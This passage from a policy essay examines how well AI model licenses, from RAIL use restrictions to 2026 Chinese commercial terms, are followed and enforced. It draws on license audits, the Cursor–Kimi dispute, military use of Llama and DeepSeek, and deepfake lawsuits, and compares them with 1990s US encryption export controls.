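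*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. Developers kept 4.2% of machine-learning licenses when they built a model into an application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a license, and developers dropped it in 314 of the 321 applications with a known license. They kept copyleft licenses 39% of the time. Programmers have decades of experience with copyleft and tools that check for it.

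Neither study explains why one found 0.4% and the other 4.2%, but they counted different things. The 2025 study included popular models whether or not they disclosed their training data. The 2026 study drew only from the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that list their training datasets, and calculated survival only from chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a recognizable license.

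The later study also counted chains, so a model with ten listed datasets can appear ten times for each application that uses it. A few well-documented models can therefore change the average a lot. The later study also covered far fewer applications than the first, about 24,000. For these reasons, the tenfold difference is not evidence that developers became more careful.

In February 2026, the third audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), looked at models and datasets under three permissive licenses, which require little more than keeping the license text and copyright notice. It did not cover use restrictions. The full license text was missing from 95.8% of the models and 96.5% of the datasets. Of 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent organizations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven had both the text and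 a notice. Among applications using models that had both, only 5.75% kept the notice.

Developers omit a one-line credit about as often as they omit a list of forbidden uses, although the studies measured the two differently. RAIL labels therefore seem to disappear more from neglect than from resistance. The same programmers usually license their own code properly, since 92% of the applications included a full license text. Hugging Face treats a model's license mainly as a tag on the model's page, so there is often no license file to copy.

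None of the audits examined what the applications do, so they can't show how often people break use restrictions. A code-suggestion tool that lost StarCoder's label may have nothing to do with surveillance, and a surveillance company could keep the label while ignoring its terms. The audits are better evidence against the hope that these licenses would spread norms of responsible use, because someone who builds on an application with no label may never learn that the restrictions exist.

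### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The best-known dispute over attribution involved a company large enough to afford lawyers who read licenses. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software, and presented it as its own work. Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Moonshot released its Kimi K2 models under the MIT license with one added clause, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the model's name in its user interface. A user's comment on *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes the same clause with the name "Kimi K2.5". Natural 20, a newsletter, put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167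 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue threshold.

A developer called Fynn found the connection within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that recorded it and saw a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again. Fynn's post got 2.6 million views.

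Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Cursor executive Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. Co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss", as quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

A Moonshot employee reportedly complained about the license in a post that later disappeared. But the company's official statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

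The statement did not mention the display clause. If the partnership replaced the public license, Cursor may never have had to show the name. Otherwise, Moonshot apparently chose not to enforce the clause. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at first. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, but this alone would not satisfy the clause because a technical report is not a user interface.

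In terms of the compliance inequality, detection depended on a slip that Cursor could easily have avoided. Cursor was easy to reach and had plenty of money, but Moonshot had little reason to fight a prominent customer of its hosting partner, especially one whose success advertised Moonshot's model. Publicity led Cursor to promise, without any legal action, to name the base model next time.

### The 2026 licenses for hosting companies

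Hosting companies have usually owed nothing to the developers whose models they run. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs suggested that Chinese developers might start charging them, an idea it called "paid weights". Moonshot published a license for its new model, Kimi K3, that did not let everyone host it for free. A day later, Dina (2026) incorrectly wrote in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that the model's open-source terms let anyone do so.

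Moonshot AI's short license for K3 applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving others access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. If the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

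The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. A startup that earns $19 million entirely from hosting K3 needs no agreement, while a large cloud company needs one before it sells its first K3 query. A company over the threshold also needs the agreement to build K3 into its own commercial product.

The license keeps the display clause, now with the name "Kimi K3", but exempts anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner". A company in Cursor's position could use K3 through a certified host without showing the name. Moonshot seems to care more about payment from the host than credit from the host's customers.

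Other Chinese developers set different restrictions, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). MiniMax released its M2.7 model in April with a ban on all commercial use without written permission. Developers complained, and two months later the license for M3 let smaller businesses use the model commercially if they displayed its name and sent MiniMax a single notice. The restrictions in Alibaba's license for its best model, Qwen3.8-Max, apply to hosting companies and makers of coding and office assistants, and the license names Alibaba's own products as examples of such assistants. Translation and shopping tools are exempt, so Alibaba apparently wants to restrict only its competitors.

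| Model | Who needs permission | Revenue threshold | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M3 | Makers of commercial products | $20 million a year from the product | Get authorization |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting companies | $20 million a year, whole group | Sign an agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosting companies, makers of coding and office assistants | $50 million a year, whole group | Sign an agreement |
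| GLM-5.3 | Hosting companies | $10 billion a year, whole group | Pass a security review |

These terms apply mainly to the strongest models. Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under the Apache license. Forkast describes the threshold on the Max model as a way to collect royalties once businesses using it have grown. But Alibaba tightened its terms for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model released in late August, so that hosts and assistant makers of any size need permission to use it commercially.

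Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Western developers, by contrast, are adopting open licenses, as Google did with Gemma 4.

### Who signed, who paid and who waited

Kimi K3 is the best test of whether hosts take these terms seriously. Interconnected called the $20 million revenue threshold in its terms "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Fewer platforms seem to exceed it in China, where Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. The term therefore mostly affects the big Chinese cloud companies and hosts outside China.

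Two companies have publicly confirmed deals with Moonshot. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange in July that it would share revenue from Kimi, without giving the percentage. The head of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed to Reuters that it has a commercial agreement. DigitalOcean is paying for permission to use the model, help with running it, and early access to the next one.

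Many other hosts offer K3. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. According to TMTPost's *免费的代价*, the hosts include Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten, Modal and DeepInfra, and many run the model on computing power they bought themselves. The article does not identify which of them signed an agreement. The matching prices could mean that the hosts share revenue with Moonshot or that they copied its price.

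Microsoft, Amazon and Google were still negotiating with Moonshot over K3 in late August. According to Huxiu, citing Reuters, the talks were at an early stage and Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the companies would earn from the model. The three companies could have downloaded the weights in July like anyone else, and the licenses on earlier models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had let cloud companies sell access without sharing revenue. Their decision to negotiate is some of the best evidence that a license on open weights has changed what a company does, though they may have had other reasons to wait, such as wanting technical support or worrying about the politics of selling a Chinese model.

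TMTPost attributes the delay in the talks to the difficulty of measuring K3's revenue and usage. A small host sells K3 by the token (a short piece of text), so its income from the model is easy to calculate. Amazon might sell K3 as part of a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, with discounts and reserved capacity, and would have to agree with Moonshot how much of that money came from K3. Moonshot also needs to check the usage figures, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data. So a licensor can struggle to find out how much its model is used even when it knows exactly who is using it.

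There is little sign yet of substantial income from any of these licenses. Huxiu judges that so far they have mainly given the parties a basis for negotiation.

Hosts can also choose a different model. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the plain MIT license, which lets hosts offer it without paying a fee, and instead raised the price of its own hosted service by 350% at peak times. As long as hosts can get a model that good for free, Moonshot can't ask them for much more than K3's advantage over V4-Pro is worth.

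### The security review in GLM-5.3's license

One of the new licenses includes a safety term. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, initially withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, then published them on August 25, 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the license as nearly identical to the MIT license, with one extra condition. A hosting company whose group has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works.

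The clause is oddly targeted as a safety measure. The companies above the threshold are among those most likely to have security teams and to investigate abusive customers, while a host with $9 billion in revenue needs no review, and neither does a criminal who downloads the weights. The clause could still help, because the largest cloud companies could offer the model to far more people than a small host could. But controlling the review also gives Z.ai bargaining power with companies that compete with its own hosted service, and it doesn't have to explain a refusal.

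noze points out that for almost everyone else the license works like MIT. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the actual MIT license, and by September 2 people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the larger model. noze names no company that has gone through the review, so it is not clear whether the clause has changed anything.

### Takedowns by sharing sites

A licensor can also ask sites that distribute a model to remove it. In the United States, a website avoids liability for its users' copyright infringements if it promptly removes material after a notice from the owner. The site therefore has good reason to comply without working out whether anyone owns a copyright in model weights.

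In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within days. Meta sent takedown notices to sites including GitHub, where one notice targeted a program for downloading the leaked files. The weights kept circulating through file-sharing networks, which have no central operator to notify. The episode is weak evidence about use restrictions because Meta was objecting to unauthorized copying, not to any particular use.

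Outside rights holders have used the same pressure. In 2023, according to Jewitt and colleagues, a Danish group representing authors and publishers forced the removal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books taken from a pirate library. The dataset had carried an MIT license label. Several companies had already trained models on it, and the removal did not undo that training.

Sites also remove models under their own rules. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. It lost its card processor that month anyway, because it still allowed other adult content. Users moved many of the banned models to other sites, including Hugging Face.

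Payment companies had more power over Civitai than most licensors have over their users, because Civitai needed card payments every day. A takedown makes a model harder to find, which probably stops some casual users, but it doesn't remove copies people already have.

### Why terms about money do better

Large companies have already negotiated over revenue terms, but they have rarely done so over bans on harmful uses. One reason is that hosting companies have to advertise the models they sell, so Moonshot can find unlicensed hosts by reading their price lists and does not need the fingerprinting methods that researchers have developed. Moonshot also knows whom to sue, and the hosting company has assets.

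Suppose a host expects to earn $10 million a year from K3, and Moonshot wants 30% of it. The host saves $3 million by not paying. If the chance of detection is 95% and the chance of enforcement is 40%, the host should pay as long as enforcement would cost it more than about $7.9 million. A large cloud company could lose that much by withdrawing a model that its customers had built products on, but someone using K3 at home to harass a former partner faces no comparable loss.

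Moonshot also has more reason to enforce this term than it would have to enforce a ban on surveillance, because a successful claim brings in money. Courts are more willing to enforce promises to pay, too. Moonshot can reward companies that sign, as it does by giving DigitalOcean early access to new models, while a developer that bans surveillance usually offers nothing in return for compliance.

Commercial terms can also be hard to enforce, as Cursor's use of Kimi shows. It went undetected until someone intercepted the traffic, and Moonshot had business reasons not to pursue it. Commercial terms work best when the user has to show the model to customers and the licensor loses money by not enforcing them.

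A developer could also enforce moral terms through hosts, by requiring every licensed host to ban surveillance and close the accounts of customers who break the rule. Moonshot did not do this in K3's public license, which lists no forbidden uses and only requires users to obey applicable law. A rule for hosts would not cover anyone who runs the model privately. K3's license exempts internal use from its commercial terms, so a police force that runs the model on its own computers, and shares neither the model nor its outputs with anyone else, doesn't have to pay Moonshot or ask its permission.

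## Users the terms have not stopped

The best-documented breach of a ban on military use became known in 2024, when six Chinese researchers published their own account of it. They had built ChatBIT, a chatbot based on Meta's Llama, to answer questions about military intelligence. Two of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

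### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a Llama model with 13 billion weights that the researchers fine-tuned on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four standard measures than Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that other developers had made from a Llama model of the same size. These measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer.

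The result is modest, because the measures reward similar wording and a model fine-tuned on military dialogues should beat a general-purpose one on military questions. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes one of the paper's examples, in which ChatBIT correctly explained what the US Army Research Laboratory does and Vicuna got it wrong.

Pomfret and Pang reported on the paper for Reuters in November 2024, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told them that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch.

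Accounts differ on which Llama model the researchers used, and the model determines which license they broke. They almost certainly used the first LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it was Llama 2, released in February 2023, and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2. But Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, according to Mintlify's *Llama 2 Community License*. Zhang and colleagues call their base model "LLaMA-13B", and Vicuna, which they use for comparison, came out months before Llama 2. Another version of the Reuters text, in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, refers only to "an earlier Llama 13B".

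News coverage quoted the military ban from Meta's acceptable use policy for later models. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first LLaMA model, was stricter. It allowed copying "solely for your non-commercial research purposes" and prohibited using, copying or modifying the model for "military purposes" or surveillance.

Meta's permission to copy the weights depended on the purpose, which on paper gave it a better copyright claim than most licensors have. If copyright covers weights, Meta could argue that every copy the ChatBIT researchers made for a military tool was infringing. A contract claim would be harder, because the researchers may have used the leaked weights and never clicked to accept the license.

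Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". None of these accounts mentions a lawsuit or other legal action by Meta. Under the license, disputes go to the courts of San Mateo County, California, which could probably have done little to a military academy in Beijing. In the compliance inequality, the chance of detection was 100%, because the researchers announced what they had done, but the chance of enforcement was close to zero.

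### Prototypes and fielded systems

ChatBIT was a research prototype, and nobody outside China has shown that it became anything more. Pomfret and Pang noted that the researchers did not say whether the model was in service. The paper described planning, training simulations and command decisions as future uses to explore.

Other Chinese defense researchers worked with Llama 2. Its license, Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, did include the ban quoted in the news, because it made the acceptable use policy part of the contract. A team at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. According to Cheung, this raised the jamming strategy's score by about 25–31% in one simulation. Researchers at an institute under the arms manufacturer Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops.

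Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers", and they did not stop these users. The papers are much weaker evidence that Llama made the Chinese military more capable. A simulation of radar jamming falls far short of a working jammer on an aircraft, and researchers have reasons to make their prototypes sound useful.

### When another model will do

Soon after the ChatBIT story, the Chinese military had less reason to use Llama. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had restricted the use of some earlier models, released its R1 model under the MIT license, which does not restrict military use.

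Suppose a restricted model is worth $1 million to a military laboratory and the best unrestricted one is worth $200,000. Obeying the ban costs the laboratory $800,000. If someone then releases an unrestricted model worth $950,000 to the laboratory, obeying costs it only $50,000. Under the same license, the ban now has about a sixteenth of its earlier effect.

Chinese military purchasing records showed the substitution by October 2025. Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* counted a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. It also found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build them.

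This shift is not evidence that Meta's ban worked, because Chinese defense researchers had already shown that they would ignore the ban, and they had other reasons to switch. Beijing wants to depend less on foreign technology, a goal officials call "algorithmic sovereignty". Cheung reports that the researchers also found Llama had too little Chinese-language data. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the foreign models used in Chinese military intelligence work very likely include Meta's and those of BigScience, whose BLOOM model has a RAIL license.

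The records from 2026 name more models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to the report, the PLA asked in May for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet connection. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network for hacking exercises, and listed support for "intelligent attack" as a requirement. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province had asked for a similar facility, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

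These documents mostly show what the military wanted to buy:

| Project | Model | Furthest stage documented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatBIT (2024) | First LLaMA | Research prototype |
| Radar jamming (2024) | Llama 2 | Simulation |
| Norinco P60 combat-support vehicle (2025) | DeepSeek | Public unveiling |
| Servers for a command system (January 2026) | Qwen and DeepSeek | Purchase request |
| Cyber range (July 2026) | DeepSeek | Purchase request |

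The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products it found. Cheung and Lau describe some pilot projects but call adoption "nascent". Some Chinese military experts consider R1 too large for small drones and report that a more compact DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Militaries keep their working systems secret, so actual use could be much greater than is publicly known.

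Keeping a model on the developer's own servers doesn't fully prevent prohibited use either. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. OpenAI and Anthropic can at least close the accounts they catch, whereas Meta could take no equivalent step against ChatBIT.

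### Sexual deepfakes

The main civilian example is the use of image models to make fake nude pictures of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley noted that no developer had sued over this breach of its license. But in August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 popular "nudify" websites under public law. Users of these sites upload a photo of a clothed person and get back a realistic fake nude.

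The deepfake nude websites targeted by the San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, 2024). Deputy City Attorney Karun Tilak said that Stable Diffusion had been used to create several of them (SFist, 2024). The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) blames the adaptation of open image models more generally. It also alleges that earlier releases, and the pornographic versions made from them, keep circulating after a developer adds safeguards to a new release.

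Chiu brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a city attorney sue a business for breaking other laws. In this case, those included state and federal laws against distributing intimate images without consent. This route avoids most of the problems a licensor would face. Chiu did not have to identify the model behind each site or prove that anyone owns a copyright in model weights, that the site owners had accepted a license, or that the developer had lost money.

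He also did not have to trace individual pictures, which would have been very difficult. Chief Deputy City Attorney Yvonne Meré told the Los Angeles Times that the images carry no marks linking them to a particular website. The sites advertised openly because they needed paying customers, with slogans such as "See Anybody Nude for FREE", so a licensor could have found them as easily as he did.

The first settlement came in mid-2025, when Briver, which had run two of the sites, agreed to a permanent ban on operating such websites and a $100,000 penalty. By then, ten sites were offline or blocked in California (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). Some companies that register website addresses had helped take sites down.

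In February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis that eleven sites were down, at least in California (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Mantzarlis 2026). Chiu's office had served eight defendants, two of whom had settled. It expected to win by default against at least three others that had not responded, and was still trying to serve one more defendant.

The results track where the defendants are based. The two that settled, Briver and Richard Tang, are in New Mexico and Illinois. The three facing default judgments are companies registered in Britain and Estonia, and the one Chiu could not serve lives in China. Public law is therefore hard to enforce against distant defendants, as a license is, but it offers a better way around the problem. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Fortune (2024), explained that a default judgment could lead to orders affecting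 domain registrars, web hosts and payment companies. Such orders could shut down a site even if its owner never appears in court.

Other authorities have since seized the website addresses themselves. The US Justice Department seized several in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized twelve more under a court order (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). Those twelve sites had depicted about 1,200 people. Greig's *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (2026) reported that the district attorney would not say whether arrests or charges would follow.

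Mantzarlis writes that nudify services continue to profit, and a site that loses its address can reopen under another. According to the complaint, several defendants whose sites had gone offline were likely to restart them or open similar ones. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chiu was demanding that the two companies remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) noted that legal experts had warned the lawsuit could prompt First Amendment challenges. Prosecutors, courts and cooperative registrars achieved the shutdowns that did happen by enforcing public law, and the model licenses played no visible part.

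### The users who were deterred

ChatBIT and the nudify sites show that some people ignore use restrictions, but not how many people obey them. An engineer who reads Llama's military ban and picks another model doesn't publish a paper about the decision, and neither does a company whose lawyers reject a project before it starts.

A ban that deters most would-be violators can leave the same public record as one that deters none. Suppose that 1,000 organizations want to use a model for military work that its license forbids. If the ban deters 900 of them and 5% of the other 100 publish what they did, reporters will find five violations. If the ban deters nobody and only 0.5% of the 1,000 publish, reporters will also find five.

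Anyone who judges these licenses by the violations in the news will overstate their failure by an unknown amount. Nobody can count the hidden violations, so they don't settle how often the licenses fail. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a user can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The known violators are also a poor sample of potential violators. The ChatBIT researchers worked partly for a foreign military that no American licensor could realistically sue. The nudify site owners were allegedly breaking state and federal law already, so a license term was unlikely to deter them. Both cases are weak evidence of how an American defense contractor or a European hospital would behave, since those organizations have legal departments and reputations to protect.

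Deterrence is usually visible only when a user asks for permission, as IBM did with Crockford and the big cloud companies did with Moonshot. Meta's decision in November 2024 to let US agencies and defense contractors use Llama suggests the ban may have deterred some of them, since organizations already ignoring it would have had little use for a waiver. A survey of which models companies' lawyers had rejected, and which models the companies used instead, would be better evidence than more stories like ChatBIT's. It would also show whether those companies had dropped the forbidden project or carried it out with a different model.

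## US export controls on encryption

In the 1990s, the US government tried to keep strong encryption from most foreign users while letting Americans use it freely at home. Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like a model's weights, it is a file that anyone can copy. Unlike AI developers, the government could threaten exporters with prison and did not need to own a copyright to enforce its rules. It kept strict controls until January 2000.

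### The 40-bit limit

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Anyone who wanted to send an encryption program abroad needed an export license, which is the government's permission to ship a product, not the owner's terms for using it. Officials decided applications case by case, with a rough limit on key length for mass-market software. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996), a technical note on the office program Lotus Notes, states that the rules generally prohibited the export of software with keys longer than 40 bits.

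A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government had adopted in the 1970s, used 56-bit keys, which gives 2^16 or 65,536 times as many. The simplest attack is to try them all:

*longest possible search = 2^(key length) ÷ keys tried per second*

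On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through.

*Breaking DES anyone?* (1995), a mailing list post, explains that Netscape's export browser used 128-bit keys but revealed 88 of the bits, leaving only 40 secret. The public bits still gave some protection, because they stopped an attacker from building one enormous table of all the 40-bit keys and using it to look up the key for each new message. The attacker instead had to start a new search every time.

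Those searches soon became easy. In July 1995, Hal Finney, a programmer, posted a recording of a fictional customer's encrypted order and challenged people to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, did so with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, many of them otherwise idle. He tested an average of 850,000 keys per second, according to his announcement, which That Whispering Wolf (1995) forwarded to a security mailing list in *SSL message broken*. Searching every key at that speed would have taken 15 days, but he found the right one in eight. Doligez observed that the export version was supposed to be breakable by governments but not by amateurs, and that it had failed to keep amateurs out.

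Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, collected the public records that followed:

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Doligez | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 200 volunteers | 32 hours |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student | 3.5 hours |
| 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Volunteers with up to 14,000 machines a day | About 90 days |
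| Early 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | distributed.net, a volunteer network | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | A machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | The same machine with distributed.net | 22 hours |

Goldberg's computers tried about 28 million keys per second. At that rate, they could have tried every 40-bit key in 11 hours, but trying every 56-bit key would have taken more than 80 years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used custom chips to try 88.8 billion keys per second, which is fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

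Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, called exportable encryption "totally insecure". The description was fair for attackers with a university's computers, but most people who might have wanted to read someone else's email in 1997 did not have that computing power.

### A promise in exchange for 56 bits

On December 30, 1996, the U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed encryption from the munitions list, except for products designed or adapted for military use. The Commerce Department took over export controls on the other products. Its rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), still required a license to export them to any country except Canada, unless a product qualified for special treatment.

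Mass-market software with 40-bit keys qualified most easily. After a single review, which could take as little as seven days, the company could sell it abroad without applying again.

The government let a company export ordinary 56-bit products for two years if it submitted a business plan for developing or selling products with key recovery, which the government was promoting. Under key recovery, a third party holds a way to decrypt a user's data and must provide it to officials with legal authority, without the user's knowledge. The company had to renew its permission every six months by meeting the milestones in its plan, so it still depended on the government long after the first sale. A developer loses this kind of continuing leverage when it publishes a model's weights.

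Export law normally let companies argue that a control was pointless because foreigners could buy the same product elsewhere. President Clinton ruled out that argument for encryption, declaring that exports might do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He added that the facts about foreign products could not be presented to the public or a court without exposing classified information. The rule also denied encryption software the exclusion that applied to most published software, so posting a program publicly online could count as exporting it.

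But the rule did not cover books, so encryption source code (the text that programmers write) could leave the country freely in print, while the same text on a disk needed a license. The Bureau of Export Administration knew that people could scan printed code into a computer, and it reserved the right to control printed code later.

### Whom the controls constrained

Netscape, Microsoft and Lotus all shipped products with weakened encryption abroad. In terms of the compliance inequality, they had little choice. Anyone could buy the products and test the key length, so detection was almost certain. As American companies, they had assets and executives in the United States, where the penalties for illegal exports were severe.

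Their foreign customers had more options. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) describes several companies that sold them stronger encryption. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program called WebSecure that rerouted traffic from a 40-bit browser through its own 128-bit encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. According to a report by advisers to the Commerce Department, quoted in the paper, Brokat had won half of Europe's internet banking market by 1998. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the controls had also helped a foreign competitor sell other software.

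In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that individuals could use to encrypt email. Someone posted it on the internet, and copies reached other countries almost immediately. PGP soon adopted IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys. The US government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The investigation probably deterred other programmers, but the government could not recall the copies already abroad.

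PGP's supporters also used the exemption for books. MIT Press published the program's source code in print in 1995. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into working software. The work was slow, and they had to correct scanning errors, but once one group had done it, everyone else could download the result.

Hoffman and colleagues surveyed encryption products made outside the United States. By May 1999, they had found 805 from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. Iran was among the 35 countries, though it was also one of seven subject to the strictest US export controls.

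Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, helped pay for the survey, and some of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption products. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, but did not publish test results. A more serious weakness is that they counted products rather than users, so a little-known file scrambler from Mexico counted as much as Netscape's browser. The survey is strong evidence that a foreign bank or army could get strong encryption in 1999, but weak evidence that ordinary people abroad were using it.

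### The Lotus Notes arrangement

Lotus found an unusual way to serve foreign customers of Notes, its program for email and shared documents. By 1996, the large companies that used Notes no longer trusted 40-bit keys. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) reproduces a newspaper report in which Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, says "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution". *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996) reported that Ozzie announced the result at a security conference on January 17, 1996, the day of the report. The international edition would use 64-bit keys, like the American edition, but the US government, in practice the National Security Agency (NSA), would have a way to get 24 of the bits.

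According to Kaufman, Notes picked a random 64-bit key each time it needed to protect data. It then encrypted 24 bits of that key with a public key that the government had supplied, and attached the result to the message. Only the government had the matching private key, so it could recover the 24 bits and search the 2^40 possibilities that remained. Anyone else had to search all 2^64, almost 17 million times as many. At the speed of Goldberg's computers, the government's search would take at most 11 hours and an outsider's about 21,000 years.

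The recipient's copy of Notes enforced the arrangement. It could not read the attached field, but it had the full key and the government's public key, so it could recreate the field and compare its version with the attached one. If the field was missing or wrong, it would not decrypt the message. Kaufman admits that software alone can't prevent tampering. Most corporate customers would never have tried it, but two users who both modified their copies could have removed the field, much as people who download an AI model can remove its refusals.

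The deal also limited what the government could do. Notes left the field out of keys that only proved a user's identity, so the NSA had no shortcut for impersonating someone. The NSA also had to run a new search for each key, which suited reading selected messages better than reading everything. But all international customers depended on the secrecy of one private key. If a thief had copied it, the customers' protection against that thief would have dropped to 40 bits.

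Lotus openly acknowledged the arrangement and said it still opposed the regulations. Foreign buyers had reason to wonder whether companies that said nothing had made similar arrangements. In 1998, the Commerce Department's advisers reported that European governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

### Exemptions for banks, subsidiaries and shops

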